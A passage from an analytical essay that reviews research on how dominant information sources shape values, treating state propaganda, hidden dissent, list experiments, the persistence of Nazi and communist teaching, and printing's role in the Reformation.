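| German radio, Nazi-run, late 1930s | 65% of households by 1938 | Almost none that was legal | Deportations of Jews | +21% per standard deviation of signal | Not given |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Villages in range of its transmitters | State radio | People prosecuted for violence | About 51,000, or 10% of the total | Not given |
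| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Three quarters of the population | Pro-government networks | Vote for the government's party | −8.9 points | 65% (against the party) |
| Rede Globo, Brazil, to 1991 | Grew to most of the country | Few other soap operas | Chance of a birth in a given year | −5% | Not given |
| Berlusconi's channels, Italy, before 1985 | Part of the country | State television | Vote for his party in 1994 | About +1 point | Not given |
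| Fox News, United States, 2000 | About 35% of households | 18% for all its owner's outlets (2012) | Republican vote | +0.4 to 0.7 points | 3–28% |

The 18 percent figure follows from Prat's power index for News Corp, and Adena and colleagues cite the 65 percent figure for NTV.

The votes in the table differ widely, but the persuasion rates for messages *in favour* of a party are much closer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow make this point with an earlier estimate that NTV persuaded 10.2 percent of its audience to vote for the opposition. They also cite an experiment in Virginia that gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to the *Washington Post* and found a persuasion rate of 20 percent for voting Democratic, based on what people said afterwards. They conclude that partisan news typically persuades 10 to 20 percent of its audience. The Nazi campaign of 1933 is at the bottom of that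 range, although the Nazis had silenced almost every other party on the radio, so on these figures a monopoly broadcaster was no more persuasive per listener than an American newspaper.

A monopoly may still persuade far more people because more people hear it. At the same persuasion rate, a broadcaster that reaches 90 percent of voters wins four and a half times as many new votes as one that reaches 20 percent.

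But comparisons across countries are crude, because the campaigns differed in length, quality and how much voters already knew. Evidence from within individual countries suggests that competition weakens a source's effect on each person. Fox moved fewer votes in towns with more cable channels, and NTV had the most influence on Russians who used few other sources. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also mention a study of American newspapers from 1868 to 1940, when readers could often choose between several. It found that the arrival or closure of a partisan paper made no significant difference to the Republican vote.

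Monopoly can also make a source less persuasive by making it less credible. American newspapers' endorsements of candidates influenced readers only when they were surprising, according to research by Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang that DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss. Readers learned little from a paper that always endorsed the same side. Listeners have the same reason to discount a government station that always praises the government, and in the German cities where propaganda backfired, they moved away from its message. NTV's independence may be part of why it persuaded viewers.

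These findings suggest that a monopoly gets most of its power from reaching so many people, and some from having no one to contradict it. The advantage of being uncontradicted could be fragile, since a single rival did so much damage in Russia. Competition also has a drawback if the aim is a society that agrees. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that American cable news pushed viewers further apart between 2000 and 2008, because people chose channels close to their own views and those channels then moved them further in the same direction. The total increase was small, but about as large as the growth in political polarization measured in surveys of the American public over a decade.

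## How much of the apparent agreement was sincere?

Voters mark their ballots in secret, so the votes moved by radio and television are fairly good evidence of what people wanted. Much of the other evidence about dominant sources is what people said or did in front of someone who could punish them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but sixteen months later he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted that the monarchy would fall. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that such revolutions surprise everyone because people who have come to dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak.

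### When a person speaks out

Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they show to others. Each political camp rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, and a bigger camp can do more of both. People choose their public preference by weighing these rewards and punishments against their dislike of betraying what they believe, which grows the further they depart from it. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person hardly changes it.

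A simple version of the model shows how these considerations combine. Let x be someone's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people who publicly back the opposition. Suppose that joining a camp is worth that camp's share of the population plus the closeness of its position to x. Backing the government is then worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth S + x. The person speaks out when the second sum is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

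S ≥ 1 − x

Someone at 0.8 therefore speaks out once 20 percent of people have done so. Granovetter (1978) had called this kind of figure a threshold and defined it, for a riot, as the proportion of the group that a person must see join before joining too.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, each person speaks out once the share of the group already dissenting reaches that person's threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person at 0 speaks out regardless, but one dissenter is only 10 percent of the group, so no one else joins. If the second person's threshold drops to 10, that person joins and raises the share to 20 percent. The third person then joins, which raises it to 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are dissenting. Only the person with the 100 percent threshold holds out.

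Private preferences have hardly changed. The second person has moved from 0.8 to 0.9, and the group's average from 0.53 to 0.54, while public dissent has gone from 10 to 90 percent. The three people with thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 privately prefer the government (at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2), so they have begun to falsify their preferences just as others have stopped. A new regime's popularity can therefore be as misleading as the old one's. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments turn to indoctrination and repression partly because their leaders remember how quickly support for the previous government vanished.

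The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance. The theory fits a quiet country whether its people are frightened or content, so we need other evidence to tell which they are.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

East Germany provides some of that evidence. On Monday evenings, people in Leipzig marched after prayers for peace in the city's churches. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the first march around the city ring at about 5,000 people, and the museum's *October 2, 1989* puts the next week's at up to 20,000. On 9 October the security forces prepared for violence but held back. German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* gives that evening's turnout as 70,000, though the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported an estimate of 50,000. The usual figure for the march two weeks later is 320,000. Chazel (2003), in *De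 la question de l’imprévisibilité des révolutions*, gives nearly 500,000 for 6 November. That is close to the city's whole population, so either many marchers came from elsewhere or the figure is too high. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

This looks like the ten-person example on a large scale, and researchers have fitted threshold models to it. One of them, Norman Braun, warned that a good fit does not show that thresholds alone explain the growing crowds, and Chazel agrees. The police's restraint on 9 October made marching look much safer, which would have brought out more people the following Monday even if the crowd had not grown. Tens of thousands of East Germans had also left for the West that summer, which encouraged protest among those who stayed.

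In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann instead interprets 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade of information, in which the protests revealed how malign the regime was. In this kind of model, a crowd is informative if it is larger than people expected and includes moderates as well as known radicals. In her account, the regime could not survive once the information was public, and the demonstrations slowly faded because they had little left to reveal.

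The two accounts differ on how sincere East Germans' apparent support for the regime had been. Kuran's implies that most of the October marchers had opposed the regime for some time, while Lohmann's implies that some had tolerated it, or even believed in it, until they saw how many of their neighbours had reason not to. Turnout figures can't settle this. Chazel gives a reason to doubt that private preferences were fixed. Until early November the marchers mainly wanted a democratic East Germany, but by December their demands had shifted toward reunification, although the make-up of the crowds had not yet changed much. He also finds Lohmann's model more accomplished than her analysis of East Germany.

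The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp likewise objects that Lohmann's model lacks data. He relies on surveys from 1990, which suggest that protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, some marched because they thought marching would work, which fits poorly with Kuran's assumption that people ignore their own effect on events. But people interviewed after a successful revolution may misremember how hopeful they had been, or how long they had opposed the government.

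### Indifference, ritual and doubt

Some people who conform without conviction have no opposing view to hide. A pupil may repeat a textbook's praise of state-owned enterprises because the exam requires it and have no opinion about them. Such a pupil would not join a revolt when it became safe, but would probably repeat the next textbook just as readily.

Other people perform a ritual that nobody takes as a statement of opinion. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan, and his customers barely notice it. He displays it to show that he obeys. Havel adds that the slogan also spares him the shame of displaying a sign that admits he is afraid.

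The political scientist Lisa Wedeen found something similar in Syria under Hafez al-Assad, whom officials praised as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Syrians behaved as if they revered him, but in Wedeen's account few believed such claims or thought that others did. This is a problem for the simplest reading of Kuran's theory, in which people revolt once they discover how many others disagree. Syrians could know that their neighbours were pretending without knowing whether they would take a risk. Making people repeat absurdities also demonstrated the regime's power.

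In his study of the last Soviet generation, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak describes members of the Communist youth league who voted unanimously for resolutions they had hardly listened to, then got on with work and friendships they cared about. Many of them also sincerely valued equality, education and other socialist ideals, so Yurchak rejects the idea that they had a false public self and a true private one. Their votes were very little evidence of what they did or didn't believe.

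Some people have doubts about what they profess but still believe it. A Catholic who questions one doctrine may still choose the Church in a secret ballot. Counting every doubt as hidden opposition would make almost any society look insincere.

### Counting supporters without identifying them

A list experiment estimates support for someone without asking any individual to reveal their view. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used one in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* They randomly divided about 1,600 people into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's. Interviewers asked how many of the politicians each person supported, but not which ones. The first group supported 1.11 on average and the second 1.92. Because the groups were random, the difference of 0.81 implies that 81 percent supported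 Putin. When asked directly, 86 percent said they did, so there was little sign of pretence.

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the results changed when the team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022. This time they asked about more figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear or flatter, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Where they used more than one list, the table gives the range.

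| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

Support for Putin was about 20 percentage points lower when Russians were asked only how many leaders on a list they supported than when they were asked about him directly. This doesn't show that 20 percent of Russians were lying to pollsters, because support for Castro and Brezhnev fell by about as much. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. If fear explained the gap for Putin, Russians would have to have been just as nervous about Castro,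 yet willing to speak freely about Navalny, the opposition leader, just after his arrest. Frye and colleagues think it more likely that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some pretence.

Their explanation isn't certain either. They accept that the undercounting may differ from one politician to the next, and if it does, the lists can't show how popular any of them is. It also isn't clear why people undercount. Careless answers alone would pull every estimate toward 50 percent, but in 2021 support for Castro and Brezhnev fell from above 50 percent to well below it, and support for Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate, fell from 30 to 18 percent. The method is also imprecise, and the 81 percent support for Putin in 2015 could plausibly have been anything from 70 to 91 percent. Nor does it protect someone who supports nobody on the list, because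 an answer of zero reveals their view.

List experiments in China have found larger gaps. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) asked Chinese internet users four common questions about support for the regime and found support 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower with lists than with direct questions. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that over 90 percent supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent when asked through lists. They consider even that an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list to protect them. However, these gaps are close to the one for Castro in Russia, where fear was an unlikely cause. Some Chinese respondents probably do hide their opposition, but the gap alone doesn't show how many.

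Sincere support can also depend on a source's dominance. IStories (2024) reports that 85 to 87 percent of Russians approved of Putin in the Levada Center's polls that year. Even if they all meant it, many might answer differently if they heard more criticism of him, as NTV's effect on the 1999 election suggests. A list experiment can't detect this dependence, because it tests only whether people mean what they say.

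### Mistaken beliefs about other people

People can also conform to a view that hardly anyone holds. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) privately asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes. Most of the others were from the same neighbourhood, but almost three quarters of the men guessed too low.

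The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man could then choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men told the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men told the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The number who had such a job did not clearly rise, and the follow-up relied on the husbands' reports.

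Nobody had tried to change the Saudi men's minds about women working. In Kuran's model, too, people respond to how much support they *expect* an opposition to have, so correcting a mistaken guess can change their behaviour without changing their private preferences. The Saudi case also shows that public conformity doesn't always exaggerate agreement, since these men were more united than they realized.

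In a Rwandan experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to one of two radio dramas, one about reconciliation between two feuding villages and the other about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' own beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it did change what they thought other people accepted on matters such as marriage between groups and open disagreement.

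The reconciliation drama also changed listeners' behaviour. When the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes to share, listeners to the health drama tended to hand control to a local official, while listeners to the reconciliation drama were more likely to argue over the equipment and manage it together. The reconciliation listeners did not change their stated beliefs, as they presumably would have if they had simply been trying to please the interviewers. The study covered only a few communities, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

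### Japan's hidden Christians

Private belief can survive public conformity for a long time. Catholic missionaries reached Japan in 1549, and by the early seventeenth century perhaps 300,000 Japanese were Christian. The shogun's government banned the religion nationwide in 1614. It later required households to register with a Buddhist temple, and officials in Nagasaki made residents step on images of Christ or Mary every year. Christians in some nearby villages complied but kept baptizing their children in secret. They prayed before statues of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion, which they used to represent Mary.

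In 1865 a group of villagers approached a French priest in Nagasaki's new church and told him that they shared his faith. Christianity was still banned, and the government deported more than 3,000 people from their district before lifting the ban in 1873. By then families had conformed in public for about two and a half centuries.

But their religion was no longer quite the one the missionaries had taught. They had no priests and few texts, and had passed on Latin and Portuguese prayers by ear until hardly anyone understood the words. Many rejoined the Catholic Church, but others kept the practices they had inherited from their parents.

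### What conformity does to the measurement of variety

In the ten-person example, 20 percent of possible pairs publicly take opposite sides, both before and after the revolt, but 44 percent are on opposite sides in their private preferences. Anyone measuring homogenization from public behaviour would greatly overestimate it, as would anyone relying on temple registers around Nagasaki. Records of public behaviour are usually all that survives, so most estimates of how far a canon or a school united people's values are probably too high. Choices that nobody policed are a better guide, such as the names German-American parents gave their children after the language bans.

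Treating every conformist as a secret dissenter would overstate how much of the agreement was pretence, because what one generation pretends to believe, the next often believes sincerely. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that children hear only the opinions their elders dare to express. If parents keep their objections to themselves, their children may sincerely support the existing order because they have never heard the case against it.

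England after 1559 seems to have followed this course. Many parishes had removed their altars reluctantly, and some people hid Catholic vestments in case the old religion returned. The historian Eamon Duffy concludes that by the end of the 1570s a generation was growing up that knew only Protestant worship and did not regard the Catholic past as its own. Catholicism survived best among families, often wealthy ones, that could shelter a priest. In Japan, too, only tens of thousands of hidden Christians remained by the 1860s. Persecution had killed some of the original converts, but most of their descendants had presumably become ordinary Buddhists.

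Outward conformity appears to have become sincere where neither parents nor anyone else still taught an alternative. The Japanese villages that secretly stayed Christian had baptisms and lay leaders who remembered the prayers. The younger marchers in Leipzig in 1989 had attended only East German schools, but they could meet in churches, and many East Germans could watch West German television.

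## How long did the taught values last after the source lost control?

Catholicism survived in some Japanese villages for 250 years after only about 65 years of open teaching, but in England, where it had been dominant for roughly 900 years, most people seem to have lost their attachment to it within a generation. How long a source's values survive after it loses control (their persistence) therefore doesn't necessarily depend on how long it was dominant. The best measurements of persistence come from Germany, where two dictatorships ended abruptly and interviewers could later question people who had grown up under them.

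### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) reproduces a maths exercise that gave the number of Jews in Germany and the total population, then asked what percentage were "aliens" (0.8 percent). Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook were about racial ideology.

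Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, examined whether these lessons outlasted the regime. They used responses from about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted someone as a committed antisemite only if that person answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to all three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

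About 10 percent of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 3 percent of those born after 1950. After adjustment for education and other factors, the share in the 1930s cohort was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 percent among everyone else. Part of this gap exists because older Germans are more antisemitic in general, and it shrinks to 3.9 points when the cohort is compared only with other people born before 1950. Age can't easily explain the rest, because people born in the 1920s, who are older, were less than half as likely to meet the definition.

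That last comparison fits the theory poorly, since people born in the 1920s had Nazi schooling too. When Voigtländer and Voth separated the sexes, they found that women born in the 1920s did include more committed antisemites than usual, but men did not. Both sexes scored higher on the average of all seven questions about Jews. Many of the most extreme men had probably died, because fanatical young Nazis often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat force of the SS, which suffered very heavy losses. In places with more antisemitic activity in the 1920s and 1930s, fewer men of that cohort survived to answer the survey. Some survivors may also have changed their minds at the front or in captivity.

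A child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth argue that children can pick up prejudice before they start school. But this cohort also lived through bombing, flight and hunger, and comparing birth years can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of the lessons. It also can't rule out that some cohorts are more candid than others about a view that became taboo after 1945.

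Several parties campaigned mainly against Jews in elections between 1890 and 1912. In towns where these parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s added 4.3 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites. Where they had averaged 10 percent of the vote, the same estimates imply that it added 8.3 points. Wartime hardship alone would not obviously produce this pattern, although people might have blamed Jews for the hardship more readily where the prejudice already existed. The pattern also means that teaching much the same lessons everywhere widened the differences between towns.

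Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organizations over radio by elimination. If radio, cinema or the local party had been the main influence, the 1930s cohort should be especially antisemitic in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per head. None of these made a detectable difference. But schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, so there were no towns without them for comparison, and the number of radio subscribers is a poor guide to what children heard in class or at a neighbour's house. Places with stronger radio signals had more deportations of Jews in the late 1930s, so radio may have influenced what adults did at the time more than what children believed for life.

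### East Germans and the state

East Germans lived under communism for about 45 years. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say this was mostly or only the state's job. The gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier.

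Self-interest explains some of this, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. Allowing for the transfers removes about a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from what schools and newspapers taught, or from people being used to a state that provided everything. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions decide how a person's life turns out, as communist ideology held, but they could also have concluded this from experience.

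Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that East and West Germans would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification. They assumed the gap would keep narrowing at its 1997 to 2002 pace, which was between 2.3 and 6.9 points over the five years, depending on the question. A 16-point gap that narrows by 2.3 points every five years would close in about 35 years, and a 15-point gap that narrows by 6.9 points would close in about 11. Adding the seven years between reunification and the first survey gives 18 to 42 years. Among people who answered in both years, the gap narrowed by about a third less on average, so roughly two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds and one third from younger people replacing older ones.

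Convergence then slowed: the gap between East and West Germans on support for the sick fell from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but only to 9.8 by 2017. In the averaging model, where a gap shrinks by the same fraction in each period, only about 3 points would have remained in 2017. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, closing the rest would take another 98 years. On average, individual East Germans had stopped moving toward West German views, and most of the convergence that continued came from younger generations replacing older ones. Meanwhile, West Germans had themselves come to want more from the state.

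About three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If they disliked state provision more than those who stayed, East Germans would have favoured it more than West Germans even without any teaching. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone had caused the gap, the same people's views should not have converged between 1997 and 2002, as they did. This argument applies better to the part of the gap that closed than to the part that remains.

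### What communism taught by accident

East Germany joined a rich democracy almost overnight, so its people may be unusual. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared attitudes in formerly communist countries with those elsewhere. People in the formerly communist countries supported democracy and markets less and state welfare more, and the differences were larger among those who had lived longer under communism. Years under communism as an adult mattered more than years as a child, which suggests that everyday life under the system shaped these attitudes at least as much as school did. Communist governments also promoted equality between the sexes for decades, but people who had lived longer under communism were no more supportive of it.

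Communist rule also left behind distrust, which no government set out to teach. Costa-Font, Garcia-Hombrados and Nicińska (2023), in *The institutional origins of vaccines distrust*, analyzed a 2018 survey of 122 countries. People who had lived under Soviet-style communism had less trust in their government, in medical advice and in their neighbours, and the loss was twice as large for government as for neighbours. They also trusted vaccines slightly less, by about 2 percent, even though communist vaccination campaigns had been effective, with Czechoslovakia among the first countries to eliminate polio.

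Costa-Font and colleagues found that trust fell further the longer someone had lived under communism, and they conclude that communism, rather than the upheaval that followed it, caused the distrust. But the people who had lived longest under communism also went through the economic collapse of the 1990s as adults, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Could a hatred last six hundred years?

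These effects all lasted within the lifetimes of people who had lived under the regime. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) reports a much longer persistence, which would need many generations to pass a value on. German towns whose people massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 also saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazis more votes. After 1933 the authorities deported more Jews from these towns. The link was weaker in cities with much trade or immigration. Many of these towns had no Jewish community for centuries, so people would have been passing on a hatred of Jews without any living among them.

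Economists have found many such links across centuries, but some may be false. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost every way, so 300 towns provide much less independent evidence than 300 unrelated cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated maps of 250 towns, giving each town two characteristics that were unrelated to each other but similar to those of nearby towns. A standard test should find a link between the two characteristics in about 5 percent of such maps, but it did so in 38 percent. Müller and Watson (2024) also conclude that such data produce false findings, even with the usual corrections.

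Conley and Kelly then rechecked one leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for regional trends and for the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. For the link between medieval massacres and the Nazi vote, the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance rose from about 1 percent to 7 percent, and the link was indistinguishable from zero under a more cautious method. This was still one of the better results of the 30. For one of the country comparisons by Schulz and colleagues, who studied the medieval Church's marriage rules, the probability rose to 28 percent.

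Conley and Kelly stress that these effects may still be real, but that the available data can't show whether they are. They also tested only the Nazi vote, one of several outcomes in the study of the massacres. Their criticism applies to the finding about old election results, which compares places, but hardly to the finding about Germans born in the 1930s, which compares people of different ages in the same country.

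### The two durations side by side

The first column of figures in the table is based on recorded dates, but historians have to judge how dominant each source was in those years. The last column gives the basis for each estimate of persistence. The table omits the New Testament and the Qur'an because people still teach from them.

| Source | How long it was dominant | How long its values outlived it | Basis for the estimate of persistence |
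|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church in England | Roughly 900 years, to 1559 | About 20 years for most people, far longer for a minority | Historians' judgement |
| Catholic missions around Nagasaki | About 65 years, to 1614 | About 250 years in some villages, in altered form | Historians' judgement |
| Medieval Church's marriage rules | Up to about 1,000 years | About 500 years | Measured, but disputed |
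| Zhu Xi's commentaries in China's examinations | About 590 years, to 1905 | At least 105 years for the value placed on schooling | Measured |
| Fouillée's schoolbook in France | About 65 years, to 1945 | Unknown | None |
| *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* | About 65 years, to 1991 | Unknown | None |
| BBC | About 33 years, to 1955 | Unknown | None |
| Berlusconi's channels in towns with early access | A head start of up to about five years, to 1985 | At least nine years | Measured (votes) |
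| Nazi schools and youth organizations | 12 years, to 1945 | At least 61 years | Measured |
| East German state | About 45 years, to 1990 | At least 27 years | Measured |
| Communist governments elsewhere | About 40 to 70 years, to around 1990 | At least 27 years, including unintended distrust | Measured |

Values did not reliably last longer when their source had been dominant for longer, and even twelve years of Nazi schooling left traces for at least six decades. Most of the measured durations are minimums, because the values were still detectable when researchers last checked.

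### What carried the values onward?

The best-documented way that taught values lasted is that parents passed them on. Among Germans born in the 1990s, after reunification, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to provide financial security, wherever they lived. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found in a working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, that a town's old votes for antisemitic parties predicted people's views today better if their families agreed about foreigners.

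Neighbours and friends seem to matter as well. After 1945 millions of ethnic Germans fled west from the Red Army, and the authorities sent them wherever enough housing had survived. In towns that took in many of them, people's views today depend less on how the town voted before the war. East Germans who moved to the West also hold views closer to those of West Germans, though people who already thought that way may have been more likely to move.

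Families and neighbours passed on only part of what the Nazis had taught. People born in the 1930s made up about 17 percent of those surveyed, so their extra 5.8 percentage points of committed antisemitism added about one point (0.17 × 5.8) to the national share of committed antisemites, which was between 4 and 5 percent. Most, but perhaps not all, of that point will disappear as they die. In towns where Nazi teaching had been most effective, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more antisemitic than the towns' earlier history would predict.

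Institutions can keep a value going after its original sponsor has gone. The schools that had prepared candidates for China's examinations could go on teaching after the exams were abolished in 1905. A change of government may also leave the same people in their posts. Voigtländer and Voth cite the historian Tony Judt's figure that 94 percent of judges and prosecutors in Bavaria in 1951 were former Nazis. This shows how little an official change of doctrine can alter an institution's staff, though it doesn't show that these officials spread antisemitism.

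After 1945, the occupying powers and later German governments rewrote textbooks and banned hate speech and Holocaust denial, so law did not sustain antisemitism in Germany. The working paper finds more antisemitism today in the former American and French occupation zones than in the British and Soviet ones. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the British focused on major offenders, whereas the Americans investigated and punished so many ordinary people that they caused lasting resentment. But there were only four zones, each a large region with its own religious and political history, so the differences between them may have little to do with how the occupiers behaved.

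## What ended the dominance of single sources?

Defeat in war ended the Nazi schooling of German children within months. In most other cases the cause is harder to identify, and researchers have credited new media, lost rewards, foreign broadcasts and legal competitors.

Researchers have mostly tried to explain why single sources lost their dominance by studying places where they did, which makes each cause look stronger than it was. To judge whether printing presses led cities to leave the Catholic Church, for example, we also need to know how many cities acquired a press and stayed Catholic. Natural experiments help, but we learn little from them about sources that are still dominant, since hardly anyone writes about why a monopoly didn't fall.

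### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and cheaper paper and ink helped cut the price of books by about 85 percent. Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517, and over the next three years his publications sold more than 300,000 copies. The typical Protestant pamphlet was about eight pages long and easy to hide. Authors wrote these pamphlets to be read aloud to people who couldn't read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually reached a new city when a printer there reprinted it.

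Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In the raw data, they were if anything slightly less likely. But presses were more common in large cities and cities with bishops, and bishops resisted the Reformation. Rubin therefore adjusted for population, bishops, universities, political independence, and distance to Wittenberg and Zurich, where the two main reformers worked.

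He then made a second estimate using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. If being near Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more likely, then any relationship between distance and religion is due to printing.

| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant with a press, after adjustment | Estimate using distance from Mainz |
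|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear difference | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The two columns differ widely, which Rubin explains by noting that the Church was one of the biggest early customers for print. Presses therefore went to places where it was strong, and this hides much of their effect in the simpler comparison. His explanation is plausible, but the larger figures depend entirely on the assumption about Mainz. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities closer to Mainz also grew differently in the sixteenth century, which could have affected their religion, though Rubin finds no such link among his own cities. When Rubin used a different statistical method, the effect for 1600 disappeared. In the published version, Rubin (2014) claims an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. The direction of the effect seems more certain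 than its size.

The estimates also leave out countries such as Italy and Spain, where every city in the data stayed Catholic. Venice had many presses but never became Protestant, and neither did Cologne, one of the leading printing cities in the German lands. Rubin's figures therefore measure the effect of a press only where a city's religion was still in doubt. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, likewise question whether Protestants dominated the press elsewhere in Europe as they did in the German lands in Luther's early years.

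The number of printers in a city may have mattered, as well as whether it had any. Books were so costly to move that many cities had a single printer with a local monopoly, according to an LSE summary of work by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold. Their paper *Media, markets and institutional change* found that printers produced more Protestant works in cities where more firms were competing in 1517. Demand for Luther's writings can't have attracted those firms, because he had only just begun to circulate his arguments, although a general appetite for reform might have. A lone printer who lived on orders from a bishop presumably had more to lose by printing Luther than one of five firms looking for something to sell. Their later paper, *New media and competition* (2019), also links Protestant printing to changes in cities' institutions.

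But printing also made central control easier. The Church printed papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks and, later, its standard prayer books. Protestant governments did the same. In 1549 the English Parliament ordered every parish to use the same prayer book, and copying enough of them by hand would have been very hard. From 1555 most princes in the Holy Roman Empire could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their whole territory. Europe as a whole became more religiously varied, but a villager in Saxony was still taught one official doctrine, now from printed German texts.

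### When China stopped rewarding the canon

The Qing court abolished China's examinations in 1905 because it wanted boys to attend new schools that taught science and foreign subjects. Officials had argued that few families would choose these schools while the old texts still led to government office. Zhu Xi's doctrine lost its dominance because the state no longer wanted to select officials for mastering it, not because a rival doctrine had displaced it.

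*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) examines how abolishing the examination affected the dynasty. Each prefecture had a quota of men who could pass the entry-level examination, so abolition hurt more people's prospects where the quota was large relative to population. Across 262 prefectures, those with higher quotas per head were more likely to have people join revolutionary groups after 1905. They also had more uprisings in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended two thousand years of imperial rule.

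This is good evidence that the examinations had kept ambitious men loyal by offering them careers, but much weaker evidence about their values. A man who had spent twenty years preparing for a career that no longer existed could join a revolution without rejecting anything Zhu Xi had written, and he would even have found a justification in the *Mencius*. Bai (2019), in *Farewell to confucianism*, examines what ambitious men did instead, and connects the end of the examinations with the growth of modern firms and study abroad.

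Open attacks on Confucian morality followed within about ten years. From 1915 the magazine *New Youth* blamed Confucian teaching about the family for China's weakness. Its founder, Chen Duxiu, had passed the entry-level examination as a teenager. Critics probably had less to lose once Confucian learning no longer led to government office, but China's military defeats and the ideas that students brought back from Japan also encouraged them. Bai and Jia's comparison can't separate these influences.

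### West German television in the East

Many Western scholars and politicians credited foreign broadcasts with helping to bring down communism. East Germany seemed the clearest example, because most of its people could watch West German television and preferred it to their own. Hills and distance kept the signal from reaching most of the Dresden district, in the southeast, so researchers can compare people there with East Germans who could watch.

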